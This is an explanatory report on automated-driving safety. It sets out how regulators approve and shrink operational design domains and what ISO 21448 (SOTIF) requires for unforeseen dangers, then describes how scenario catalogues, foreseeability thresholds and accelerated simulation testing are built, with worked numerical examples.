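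Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote driving only where the vehicle can bring itself to an adequate minimal risk condition without the connection, using a system built for that purpose. A lost connection would then interrupt the trip, but the car could still stop. The standard ISO 23793-1 instead treats this manoeuvre as a function of the ordinary automated driving system. A separate system might still work where the main one does not, but it too would have to interpret the roadworks well enough to find a place to stop.

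Neither arrangement deals with the combined effect of many stops. One taxi parked beside a dark junction is a nuisance, but Axios warns that hundreds could block emergency vehicles after an earthquake or during a fire. A developer who assesses each stop separately would miss this danger.

### Who declares, approves and shrinks a domain

In all four legal systems below, manufacturers describe the domain. The systems differ in who checks the description before cars go on the road and who can change it afterwards.

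| Legal system | Approval in advance | Power to shrink the domain |
|---|---|---|
| California | Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | the DMV, and local emergency officials during an incident |
| US federal law | none | no direct power, but the regulator can order a recall |
| UN regulation (not yet in force) | a national approval authority | the authority can act against the approval |
| Britain | the Secretary of State for Transport | the Secretary of State can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |

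California has the most direct control, because a company may not deploy driverless cars there until the DMV has approved its application. Under rules adopted on 28 April and set out in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the company must test first with a safety driver and then without one. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for cars, and the DMV requires the company to certify that it has driven test miles throughout the intended domain. If odd events turn up every 10,000 miles, as in the earlier example, a car would meet only about five in 50,000 miles.

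The company must also prepare a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the DMV asks for a comprehensive description of the safety case but not all the evidence behind it, which may be long and highly technical. The DMV also dropped a plan to make operators of heavy trucks list every route, because companies said the lists would be hard to maintain. It thus approves a domain largely on the manufacturer's account of it, and relies on later reports and information requests to find problems.

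Sometimes the regulator sets a limit itself. Heavy driverless trucks, for example, may not use local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, except on a direct route between places such as depots, distribution centres and fuelling stations. Police can also close a freeway and order a detour that lies outside a truck's domain. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) notes that the truck may then need to move to a minimal risk condition.

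The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather when public safety requires it, and in November 2026 it removed freeways from Waymo's permit. The restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Local emergency officials can shrink the domain for shorter periods by declaring an area off limits. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, although a car that has stopped while waiting for help may be unable to leave. The new rules also set standards for remote staff and require companies to report immobilised vehicles.

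The federal government issues no comparable permit. Manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal regulation is specific to automated driving systems (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate a suspected safety defect and order a recall if the manufacturer does not start one. For a driverless car, the remedy is often a software update, which may change how the car behaves or keep it out of certain conditions.

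A recall can narrow a domain only indirectly, because NHTSA has to identify a defect in the vehicle, whereas California can remove a type of road from the domain directly. But a federal recall covers every affected vehicle in the country, while a California order applies only within the state.

The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and aims to replace the states' separate rules with a federal framework. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, NHTSA opened a consultation in July on new guidance, with proposed chapters on remote assistance and work zones. Comments are open until July 2027.

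Countries at the United Nations adopted common rules for automated driving systems under two treaties on 24 June 2026. CTV News reports that the parties to a 1958 agreement voted unanimously for a regulation with mutual recognition, which lets a vehicle approved in one participating country be sold in the others without further controls. The United States, Canada and China, which are not parties to that agreement, were among 13 countries that approved the same rules under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

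The 1958 version is not yet in force. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will become binding at the end of January 2027 on those that have not opted out. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected it to take effect sooner, in about a month. The 1998 version lets each country decide how much to put into its own law, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text.

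Under the UN rules, manufacturers must describe the domain's geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and traffic. The rules set no numerical threshold for driving performance and instead rely on the safety case, audits of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring after deployment. The description is therefore part of an argument that an authority has to judge, and a weak authority's approval could let a vehicle into many countries. Negotiators have also had to agree on guidance for cars outside their domain, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a compromise proposal to replace the word "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions". The proposed wording is more accurate, since a car can leave its domain just because it starts to snow.

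Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 ties a vehicle's approval to its domain. The Secretary of State may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally in the locations and circumstances where it is meant to do so. The same vehicle could therefore pass for motorways but fail for city streets. Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for ensuring that it continues to meet the standard. If the vehicle no longer meets the requirements, the Secretary of State can vary the authorisation instead of withdrawing it.

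The Act also requires any feature that relies on a person in the vehicle to give that person enough time to respond to a demand to take over. If the person does not respond, the vehicle must deal with that safely. Operators of vehicles with nobody in charge on board will need a licence. Much of this depends on secondary legislation, and in June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

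## What does ISO 21448 require for dangers nobody has foreseen?

ISO 21448 requires developers to search for situations in which a vehicle behaves dangerously even though nothing has broken. They must fix or exclude the ones they find and argue from evidence that the risk from any they missed is low enough, but they do not have to show that they found them all. ISO (2022) calls the goal the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF).

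### Faults and functional insufficiencies

The older standard ISO 26262 deals with faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a programming error. It assumes that the vehicle would be safe if everything worked as intended. That assumption fails for vehicles that have to interpret their surroundings. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of a sensor that cannot detect an obstacle in certain lighting, even though it works as designed.

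ISO calls such a limit a *functional insufficiency* and distinguishes two kinds. An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap or mistake in what the developers asked for, such as a missing requirement to recognize an uncommon road sign. A *performance insufficiency* is a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range. ISO accepts that either could count as a systematic fault, meaning one built into the design. In practice, though, engineers using ISO 26262 check the vehicle against its specification, while those using ISO 21448 check whether the specification and the technology are good enough for the road.

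The standard's 2019 predecessor covered only Levels 1 and 2. The 2022 edition covers Levels 1 to 5 and adds duties that continue after release. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as switching on a motorway feature in a city, and remote assistance when it can lead to danger. It does not cover cyberattacks or deliberate abuse.

### From a limitation to an injury

A functional insufficiency can cause harm only when something in the surroundings activates it, which ISO calls the *triggering condition*. Here is the whole chain for the sample taxi on a street where a low sun hides a pedestrian.

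| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | the camera and its software cannot pick out people against strong glare |
| Triggering condition | a low sun shines straight into the camera |
| Hazardous behaviour | the taxi does not slow down for a pedestrian who is stepping off the kerb |
| Scenario in which harm can follow | the pedestrian keeps walking, and the taxi is too close for them to get clear |
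| Harm | the taxi hits the pedestrian |

The chain can break at any step. If the taxi also has a laser scanner that detects the pedestrian, the camera's error need not affect the driving. Or the pedestrian may notice the taxi and jump back. In another of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes hard. The braking is hazardous behaviour, but it is unlikely to cause a rear-end collision unless another vehicle is following closely.

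To estimate the risk, developers need to know how often these conditions occur together. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) point out in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the standard requires developers to account for any statistical link between the triggering condition and the scenario. Suppose the sun dazzles the camera for 2% of driving time, and pedestrians cross ahead of the taxi for 5% of it. If the two were independent, they would coincide for 0.1% of the time. But in winter the sun is low when children walk to school. If pedestrians therefore cross during 20% of the dazzled time, the two coincide for 0.4% of driving time, four times as much.

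### The four areas

ISO sorts the scenarios that a vehicle may meet in use into four areas.

| | Vehicle behaves safely | Vehicle behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| Developers know the scenario | known safe (area 1) | known unsafe (area 2) |
| Developers do not know it | unknown safe (area 4) | unknown unsafe (area 3) |

Whether a scenario is unsafe depends on how a particular vehicle behaves in it, not on how difficult it looks. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of a pedestrian about to step out between two parked cars as an automated vehicle approaches, which counts as hazardous only if the vehicle behaves hazardously. The same scenario could therefore be safe for a taxi that slows down beside parked cars and unsafe for one that does not.

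Developers try to move scenarios out of the unsafe areas. Analysis, simulation and road tests can reveal an unknown unsafe scenario, which then becomes known unsafe. If the developers improve the vehicle and confirm that the improvement works, the scenario becomes known safe. They can also restrict the domain so that the vehicle should no longer encounter the scenario. In a robotics example from *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), some of the scenarios that the framework generated had dense clusters of obstacles near the robot's starting point, and these exposed gaps in its abilities. The developers could then use the same scenarios to retrain the robot.

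"Unknown" means unknown to the developers, at a particular date, for a particular version of the system. ISO notes that an insufficiency may be known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle". The sample taxi shows how the label can change:

- In March, version 7 of the software misses pedestrians in low sun, and nobody at the company has noticed. The scenario is unknown unsafe.
- In May, a test driver discovers the problem, and the scenario becomes known unsafe.
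- In July, version 8 passes a thorough set of low-sun tests, and the scenario becomes known safe.
- In September, engineers retrain the software to detect scooters better. Version 9 misses pedestrians in low sun again, but nobody has repeated the tests. The scenario is on the company's list, but its danger to version 9 is unknown.

An unknown scenario therefore doesn't have to be unusual. Every resident of the street may know about the glare, and another taxi company may have solved the problem years ago.

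### The process from specification to monitoring

The standard sets out the work in nine clauses. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises them.

| Clause | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| 5 | specify and design the system |
| 6 | identify hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable |
| 7 | search for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions |
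| 8 | modify or restrict the system where the risk is too high |
| 9 | plan the tests and set targets for them |
| 10 | test the system in known scenarios |
| 11 | evaluate the risk from unknown scenarios |
| 12 | review the evidence and recommend whether to release |
| 13 | monitor the system in use |

Any modification under clause 8 sends the developers back to clause 5, because a change that removes one danger may introduce another.

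The hazard analysis in clause 6 first lets developers drop a hazardous behaviour if each hazard it creates is either generally controllable or harmless. They must analyse everything else further, including hazards outside the domain. This filter is coarser than the scale in ISO 26262, which grades hazards by severity, probability and controllability. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) therefore argues that risk evaluation in ISO 21448, the newer standard, can look like a step backwards.

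Developers then set an *acceptance criterion*, which defines how much risk is tolerable. The standard offers several principles for choosing one. For example, the risk may have to be as low as reasonably practicable, or no higher than that of a comparable existing system. But a developer could use the first principle to justify a dangerous system by arguing that every improvement is too expensive, and the second to accept a large increase in one risk because other risks fall.

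Betschinske and colleagues work through the standard's example of an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. Such braking should be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. If all vehicles in a country travel a distance *M* each year and have *A* rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is

*B* = *M* / *A*.

With invented figures of 1,000 billion km and 200,000 collisions, *B* is 5 million km. A safety factor of two would allow one needless braking event every 10 million km. This benchmark is strict because not every needless braking event causes a collision, but lenient because it counts some human-caused collisions that the system cannot prevent.

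A low average crash rate can hide a danger to a small group. For example, a taxi might have very few crashes overall but often fail to detect people in wheelchairs. The standard therefore also requires that there be "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users", as quoted in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*. This condition protects wheelchair users only once the developers know about the problem.

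After release, developers must watch for new hazards and for changes that affect their assumptions, such as new traffic rules. Reichenbächer and colleagues describe onboard recorders that can save the scenario when the vehicle makes an emergency manoeuvre, a driver unexpectedly takes over, or the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition. But if a driverless taxi narrowly misses a pedestrian it never detected, none of these events occurs, so the company needs other ways to find such cases.

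### Restricting the domain as a safety measure

Clause 8 lists functional restrictions alongside technical improvements. The developer of the sample taxi could buy a better camera or prevent the taxi from driving towards the sun when it is less than 10° above the horizon. Software can apply this restriction easily by calculating the sun's position from the date, time and place. But the restriction would close many east–west streets to the taxi around sunrise and sunset, which may fall during rush hour in winter.

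Restricting the operational design domain, for example by excluding snow, can remove unknown unsafe scenarios without anyone having to discover them, which most technical fixes cannot do. But the vehicle has to recognise each new limit, and it may cross one in the middle of a trip.

*Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) gives an example of these drawbacks. Some highways have reversible lanes, whose direction of travel changes with demand. Keeping an automated car out of reversible lanes that lack an adequate barrier would greatly reduce the risk of head-on crashes. But drivers may not know which barriers are adequate, so the car has to judge this from its map and sensors, and may judge wrongly.

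### The US highway study

In a study for NHTSA, Becker and colleagues used the standard's 2019 predecessor to analyse a hypothetical Level 3 system that uses a camera, radar, satellite positioning and maps to keep its lane and change lanes on divided highways. They ran no simulations or road tests.

They identified four hazards:

- The car leaves its lane or the road.
- It changes lanes into a space that is occupied.
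- It fails to complete a lane change and ends up between lanes.
- It interferes with a more important safety system, such as automatic emergency braking.

The hazards ISO 21448 covers are much like those a fault analysis would identify. For example, a broken camera and a working camera dazzled by light can both cause a car to leave its lane.

The study then lists 81 triggering events that could lead to these hazards. Limits of the technology account for 59 of them: 10 for the camera, 6 for the radar, 4 for positioning and maps, 35 for the algorithms and 4 for the system as a whole. For example, the software might mistake skid marks for lane lines, or track a lorry's cab but not its flatbed trailer. The other 22 concern people and the controls they use, such as a driver who is asleep when the car asks them to take over.

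Crash records helped the researchers think of some events. For example, the system may follow the car ahead when lane markings are missing. Some drivers in fatal crash records swerved, so the researchers considered that the system might follow a swerving car out of the lane. Checking the leading car's path against landmarks could help prevent this.

The study proposes 126 measures for just two manoeuvres. Only three directly restrict the domain, while 107 concern design and 16 concern handovers and misuse. Many of the measures are requirements rather than solutions. One is that the camera should operate in all weather, including snow and fog, and many others leave the required accuracy or time blank. Becker and colleagues present the measures as examples and say that any real system needs its own analysis.

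They also found no clear rule for how specific a triggering event should be. The 2019 document has broad examples, such as road conditions that produce misleading radar echoes, and narrow ones, such as heavy woollen coats that affect ultrasonic sensors. Under a broad enough description, almost any event counts as "known". For example, a developer who has written "the camera may miss low-contrast lane markings" may still not know that the camera misses them where asphalt changes to concrete.

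Finally, the study offers a formula for systems that rely on a human driver as the fallback. Let *F* be the highest acceptable frequency of unhandled events. The system is acceptable if

*F* ≥ *P*<sub>1</sub> × [*P*<sub>2</sub> × *P*<sub>3</sub> + (1 − *P*<sub>2</sub>) × *P*<sub>4</sub>].

Here *P*<sub>1</sub> is the probability of meeting a triggering event that requires a takeover, and *P*<sub>2</sub> is the probability that the system does not recognise the problem. *P*<sub>3</sub> is the probability that the driver fails to correct the problem if there is no alert, and *P*<sub>4</sub> is the probability of the same failure if there is one.

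Suppose that the system overlooks 10% of its problems, and that drivers fail to correct 80% of those but only 5% of the ones that come with an alert. The bracket is then

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125.

The overlooked problems are a tenth of the total but cause almost two-thirds of the failures. Becker and colleagues report that US light vehicles have 43 lane-change crashes per billion miles on highways. If *F* were set at that rate, the system could encounter such a triggering event only about once in 2.9 million miles. They warn that data for all four probabilities are not readily available and that the probabilities may not be independent.

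### How can anyone measure what is unknown?

Once a test reveals an unknown unsafe scenario, that scenario is no longer unknown, so developers can only infer how many are left. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) finds that the standard provides no method or metric for determining the number and probability of hazardous scenarios, but instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all safety measures. The experts Becker and colleagues interviewed thought it unlikely that developers would ever find every unknown unsafe scenario, and no amount of testing can guarantee that they have.

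According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires developers to evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly and to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is "sufficiently low". Developers need not eliminate every unknown danger. Risk depends on how many scenarios there are, how often they occur and how much harm they do. Ten thousand unknown scenarios that each occur once in 100 billion miles would together occur once in 10 million miles, a tenth as often as a single scenario that occurs once in a million miles.

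This is a good answer in principle, because a company can count how often its vehicles behave dangerously without first listing the causes. Becker and colleagues add that developers should separate testing that looks for new problems from testing meant to demonstrate safety. If developers keep finding new unsafe scenarios during the second kind, they probably stopped searching too early.

But the estimate is reliable only if the test driving resembles later use and the software does not change in ways that matter. The standard's braking example also depends on dangerous events being independent and occurring at a constant average rate. In the San Francisco power cut, events were far from independent, because a single cause affected many taxis at once. Even when the assumptions hold, the calculation may require an impractical amount of driving, and Betschinske and colleagues found no alternative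 that could fully replace road tests.

### What learned perception adds

Most automated vehicles use neural networks to detect objects. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) applies the standard's causal chain to these networks. For example, a network may fail to recognise a new type of sign that requires drivers to stop if its developers never trained it on similar signs, and the vehicle may then drive on. If the network instead misclassifies the sign as another that also means "stop", the vehicle stops and the error does no harm, so a vehicle's correct behaviour is weak evidence that its perception works.

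Networks also make triggering conditions harder to find. Engineers can often predict from a radar's physics what will cause it to make errors, but a network may react to an image pattern that has no everyday name. For example, someone can design a sticker that causes a network to miss a stop sign. Different triggers can produce the same error and need different remedies, so engineers need to know which triggers make a network miss signs.

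The usual method of training makes rare dangers easy to neglect. In its basic form, developers adjust the network to minimise its average error over *N* examples:

(1 / *N*) × Σ *L*(*f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>), *y*<sub>i</sub>),

where *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is the network's output for image *x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub> is the correct answer, and *L* measures the error. Every example has the same weight. If 20 images in a million show a pedestrian in low sun, a network could misjudge all 20 and still be right 99.998% of the time. Developers can give dangerous cases more weight or add more examples of them, but only for dangers that they know about.

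A written domain is of limited help because it describes weather, roads and traffic, while the network receives pixels. Abrecht and colleagues argue that nobody can specify the domain at that level of detail, so developers have to collect varied data and hope it covers what they cannot specify. *When and How Severely* (2026) reports a related problem with driving models that combine vision, language and action. No single limit on sensor noise suited every driving scenario, and the scenarios that tolerated the most noise were not the ones with the fewest severe errors. A developer would therefore need to state, for each scenario, the noise level at which the model becomes unsafe and how severe its errors then are.

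The world can also change after training. Abrecht and colleagues point out that many training datasets contain no electric scooters, because nobody foresaw them when the data were collected. A network trained on such data would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian, and the vehicle might then predict that the rider will move at walking speed.

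## How are scenario catalogues built, and how can anyone tell what they miss?

Developers build scenario catalogues by gathering situations from experts, crash records, recorded traffic and simulation, and sorting them into categories. They can measure how much of each category their tests cover, but they have no direct way to detect a category that nobody has thought of.

A *scenario* adds events to the conditions that a domain lists. In *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2022) distinguish a scenario, which describes events with numbers, from a *scenario category*, which describes in words what many scenarios have in common. They say the ultimate goal is a database of every relevant scenario an automated vehicle has to cope with.

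### From a sentence to a test

Suppose a car on a motorway moves into the gap just ahead of an automated car, a manoeuvre called a *cut-in*. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed three levels of description for scenarios like this, and these levels are now widely used.

| Level | The cut-in at this level |
|---|---|
| Functional | A car changes lanes into the gap ahead of the automated car. |
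| Logical | The gap is 3.14 to 120 m. The automated car drives at 0 to 50 m/s. The other car's speed is 0.7 to 2 times that. |
| Concrete | The gap is 20 m. The automated car drives at 30 m/s and the other car at 24 m/s. |

Experts can discuss the functional version of a scenario in ordinary language. The logical version replaces the words with ranges of values, and engineers may add the probability of each value or a rule that connects two quantities. Simulators and test tracks need the concrete version, which has one value for each quantity.

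To turn a concrete scenario into a test, engineers add the behaviour they expect, in this case that the cars do not collide. The automated car is closing on the other one at 6 m/s. If the other car keeps its speed, the earlier stopping formula works with this difference in speed in place of the car's own speed. With a reaction time of 0.92 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs a gap of

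6 × 0.92 + 6² / (2 × 6) ≈ 8.5 m,

so it should pass this test easily.

Even a "concrete" scenario can leave some details unspecified. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) separates scenarios that fix a few attributes from those that fix every vehicle's trajectory. The table fixes only attributes, so one simulator might move the other car across in one second and another simulator might take four. The automated car might pass the test only in the slower version.

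Engineers can also write a cut-in as a logical condition and let software find trajectories that satisfy it. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) requires, as part of the condition, that within one to four seconds the other car comes within half a metre of the middle of the automated car's lane and stays there for 0.8 seconds. The default gap afterwards is 1 to 15 m.

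### The layers of a scene

The same cut-in could happen on a bend, in rain or beside roadworks. The German research project PEGASUS organised such variations with a model that sorts the contents of a scene into layers. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues extended the model from motorways to cities as part of VVM, PEGASUS's successor project. Their paper, *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (2020), also describes how the model grew from four layers to six.

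| Layer | Contents | A variation on the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | lanes, markings, permanent signs | the road bends |
| 2. Roadside structures | buildings, plants, guard rails | a guard rail leaves no room to swerve |
| 3. Temporary modifications | roadwork signs, covered markings | cones close the other car's lane |
| 4. Dynamic objects | vehicles, people, animals | the other car is towing a trailer |
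| 5. Environmental conditions | light, rain, wind, ice | the road is wet |
| 6. Digital information | traffic-light states, messages between vehicles | the other car transmits a warning |

The model needs detailed rules because teams that classify the same thing differently cannot easily compare their catalogues. For example, a tree belongs to layer 4 while it is falling and to layer 3 once it lies on the road. A traffic light belongs to layer 1, but its colour belongs to layer 6. The layers also let engineers simplify tests, for instance by testing path-planning software without simulating buildings or weather.

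Scholtes and colleagues restrict the model to what an observer could physically see, leaving out people's goals and expected behaviour. This makes descriptions more objective but can hide what makes a scene difficult. In Koopman's example of a hand on a stop sign, the sign belongs to layer 1 if it is fixed in the ground and to a higher layer if a worker is holding it up. To file the scene, the engineer must already know whether a worker is holding the sign, which is what the car has to work out.

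### What is reasonably foreseeable and preventable?

No catalogue can hold every scenario, so regulators have to decide which crashes a manufacturer must prevent. Under a 2021 UN regulation, an automated lane keeping system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), provides a framework for testing systems against such goals on limited-access highways. One of its sample goals is that the system prevents any accident that a competent and careful human driver could prevent.

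The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) builds *critical scenarios* by combining *risk factors*, conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. Traffic varies endlessly, but driving consists of only three tasks: perceiving, deciding and controlling the car's motion. The association therefore looks for physical causes that can disturb each task, such as glare on a camera, another vehicle cutting in, or a gust of wind.

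For traffic on highways, this produces a short list. The road can be a main carriageway, a merging zone or an exit zone. The automated car can keep its lane or change it, and another vehicle can cut in, cut out of the lane, accelerate or decelerate. That makes

3 × 2 × 4 = 24

scenarios, to which ISO adds eight for motorcycles and some general ones for other road users and obstructions. The Japanese framework has since grown beyond highways, and its March 2026 edition added pedestrian scenarios.

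The association treats foreseeability and preventability as separate questions, which gives four cases:

- If a crash is foreseeable and preventable, the car must avoid it.
- If it is foreseeable but not preventable, the car should reduce the harm.
- If it is preventable but was not foreseeable, developers should learn from it and improve the system.
- If it is neither, society has to rely on measures such as insurance.

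Only crashes that are both foreseeable and preventable fall within the scope of the association's safety evaluation. Everything then depends on where the boundaries lie, and de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, try to calculate them. Twenty experienced drivers each drove a 50 km route six times, which produced 63 hours of data and 297 cut-ins, or 4.71 an hour. The researchers then chose a threshold *ε* for how often cut-ins may fall outside the foreseeable range:

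4.71 × (1 − *P*) = *ε*,

where *P* is the share of cut-ins inside the range. If *ε* is 0.1 an hour, the range must contain 97.9% of cut-ins. One range that does so is the logical scenario in the table above, with gaps down to 3.14 m and the other car travelling at 70% or more of the automated car's speed. If *ε* is 0.01 an hour, the limits fall to 0.9 m and 10%.

The limits also depend on the statistical method. Those above come from smoothing all the data into one distribution. When de Gelder and Op den Camp fitted a curve to only the 10% of cut-ins in which the other vehicle was slowest relative to the automated car, the lowest foreseeable speed was 81% of the automated car's speed at the looser threshold and 42% at the stricter one. The two methods are not fully comparable, because the second sets a limit only on the speed ratio. Even so, a car that cuts in at 75% of the automated car's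 speed would be foreseeable by one calculation and unforeseeable by the other.

The limit at the stricter threshold is also largely an extrapolation, because fewer than one cut-in outside the range would be expected in the 63 hours of data. At that threshold, a thousand taxis that each drive ten hours a day would together encounter 100 such "unforeseeable" cut-ins daily.

Whether a crash counts as preventable depends on the driver assumed in the calculation. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 m/s and another car cuts in 16 m ahead at 21 m/s. A driver who reacts in 0.92 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of 15 m, so avoids the crash. A driver with the same reaction time who brakes at 4.5 m/s², the limit that *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios* uses to judge whether a crash is avoidable, needs 17.3 m and would crash. If the gap were 3.14 m, the cars would collide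 in about a third of a second, before either of these assumed drivers could react.

A benchmark based on human driving can set too low a standard for a machine that reacts faster than people do. It can also fail to test whether the machine notices trouble early, as good drivers do. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's framework excludes situations in which danger is only developing, such as a lorry ahead with cargo that looks likely to fall. The association argues that anticipating such dangers is part of competition between manufacturers and that uniform tests would be inappropriate. A car could therefore pass every test in the framework without dropping back from that lorry, as a careful driver would.

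### Where do the scenarios come from?

*Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods for finding unusual situations, either by detecting them in existing data or by generating them. It also distinguishes data-driven methods from those that rely on expert knowledge. Experts can identify cases that appear in no crash database, though each source misses different cases.

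| Source | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert analysis | hazards that nobody has recorded | whatever the experts do not imagine |
| Crash records | situations that defeat human drivers | situations that confuse only software |
| Recorded driving | the range and frequency of ordinary manoeuvres | rare events |
| Dashcam videos | striking events | dull events, and how often anything happens |
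| Simulation that searches for failures | dangerous combinations of known factors | anything the simulator does not model |

Experts can imagine hazards more systematically by using *guidewords*, such as "missing", "oversize" or "exploding". They combine each guideword with each item on a list of things found on roads. Most combinations are useless, but some describe real hazards that few people would have listed unprompted.

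Crash records describe real crashes, but human drivers caused most of them. People rarely crash because they misread a hand on a signpost, so these records would give little warning that an automated vehicle might. Recorded driving contains very few crashes. Even studies that follow drivers for months or years typically capture only dozens of crashes and serious near-crashes.

Software can search for failures directly in a simulator. It runs a cut-in, measures how close the cars came to colliding, changes the gap or speed, and tries again, moving towards worse outcomes. It might find that the car overlooks a cyclist only when the sun is low and the road is wet, a combination that testing all pairs of conditions can miss. But the search can vary only the quantities that someone has put into the simulator, and it can find this failure only if the simulated camera reacts to glare as the real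 one does. It also tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided, so engineers have to filter those out.

Finding something strange is also not enough to identify an edge case. Rahmani and colleagues point out that an odd object far from the road is an anomaly but not an edge case, because it creates no difficulty for the car.

### A catalogue of 347 hazards

In the conference paper *Systematizing the Unusual*, Czarnecki (2026) combined guidewords with videos and images that people had posted online. He applied the guidewords to entries in an existing classification of the road environment, using GPT-4 and GPT-5 to suggest candidate hazards. For each hazard, he then searched the web and social media for recordings, including on dashcam sites. Once he had one example, a reverse image search often found more. The method requires checking that recordings are authentic, for instance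 against news reports.

Each annotation describes the place, date, camera and general conditions, and lists every hazard with the times it is visible. One dashcam video from Burlington, Ontario, shows a vehicle bursting a tyre and then veering into oncoming traffic. Its annotation lists 11 hazards in under four seconds of footage, including a dust cloud, flying parts and an emergency swerve. Czarnecki found that AI models could help with annotation but often misidentified objects or missed cues, so people had to check the results.

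The catalogue contains 347 hazardous conditions, with 893 videos and 344 images, mostly from the United States and Canada. About 100 of the conditions came from the initial pass with guidewords. Czarnecki discovered the rest, around 70%, while looking for and studying recordings. For example, an image search for one manhole hazard might turn up another not yet on the list. When that happened, he had to add a category and sometimes revise older annotations.

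This is good evidence that expert analysis alone misses many hazards, even with a systematic method and help from language models. The exact share is less informative because it depends on how finely Czarnecki divided the hazards. Manholes alone have 11 entries, including a bouncing cover, a fire, an explosion and a pedestrian climbing out.

Some entries that sound absurd are fairly common in certain places. Czarnecki cites nearly 4,000 New York City Fire Department dispatches for manhole explosions between 2009 and 2018. Smoke may rise from the cover for minutes before an explosion, and a car that recognised this warning could keep its distance. Czarnecki expects many of the catalogue's hazards to challenge current automated vehicles, but he did not test any vehicles on them.

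People share videos of surprising events, so a collection of these videos is useful for finding rare hazards but not for estimating how often they occur. It is easy to find videos of people riding on the outside of cars but hard to find any of an earthquake striking during a bridge crossing. Most of the videos also show human drivers, so they probably under-represent hazards that affect only automated vehicles.

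### Making simulated traffic hostile

Developers may want to know how often a catalogued scenario would lead to a crash. Simulating ordinary traffic is an inefficient way to find out because most driving is uneventful. *Accelerated testing* makes dangerous events much more common in the simulation and then corrects the estimated crash rate for the change, a technique statisticians call importance sampling.

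Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* in real traffic and *g*(*x*) its probability in the hostile simulation. *R*(*x*) is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. After *N* runs, the estimated crash probability in real traffic is

(1 / *N*) × Σ *R*(*x*<sub>j</sub>) × *f*(*x*<sub>j</sub>) / *g*(*x*<sub>j</sub>).

The ratio *f*/*g* gives less weight to crashes that the simulation made artificially common. Suppose that one cut-in in 10,000 is dangerously close, and that the simulator makes half of them so. In 1,000 runs, the car meets about 500 dangerous cut-ins and crashes in 100 of them. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

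100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00002,

or one crash in 50,000 cut-ins. Ordinary simulation would need about five million runs to produce 100 crashes, so the hostile version is 5,000 times faster.

Developers must first know which scenarios to make more common. De Gelder and Op den Camp simulate ordinary cut-ins, select those that came closest to a collision, and generate more like them. This is harder in traffic with many vehicles, where the danger may build up over many small decisions. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023, Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles by trial and error to create dangerous situations. They removed uneventful moments from the training data so the vehicles learned only from critical ones. They reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

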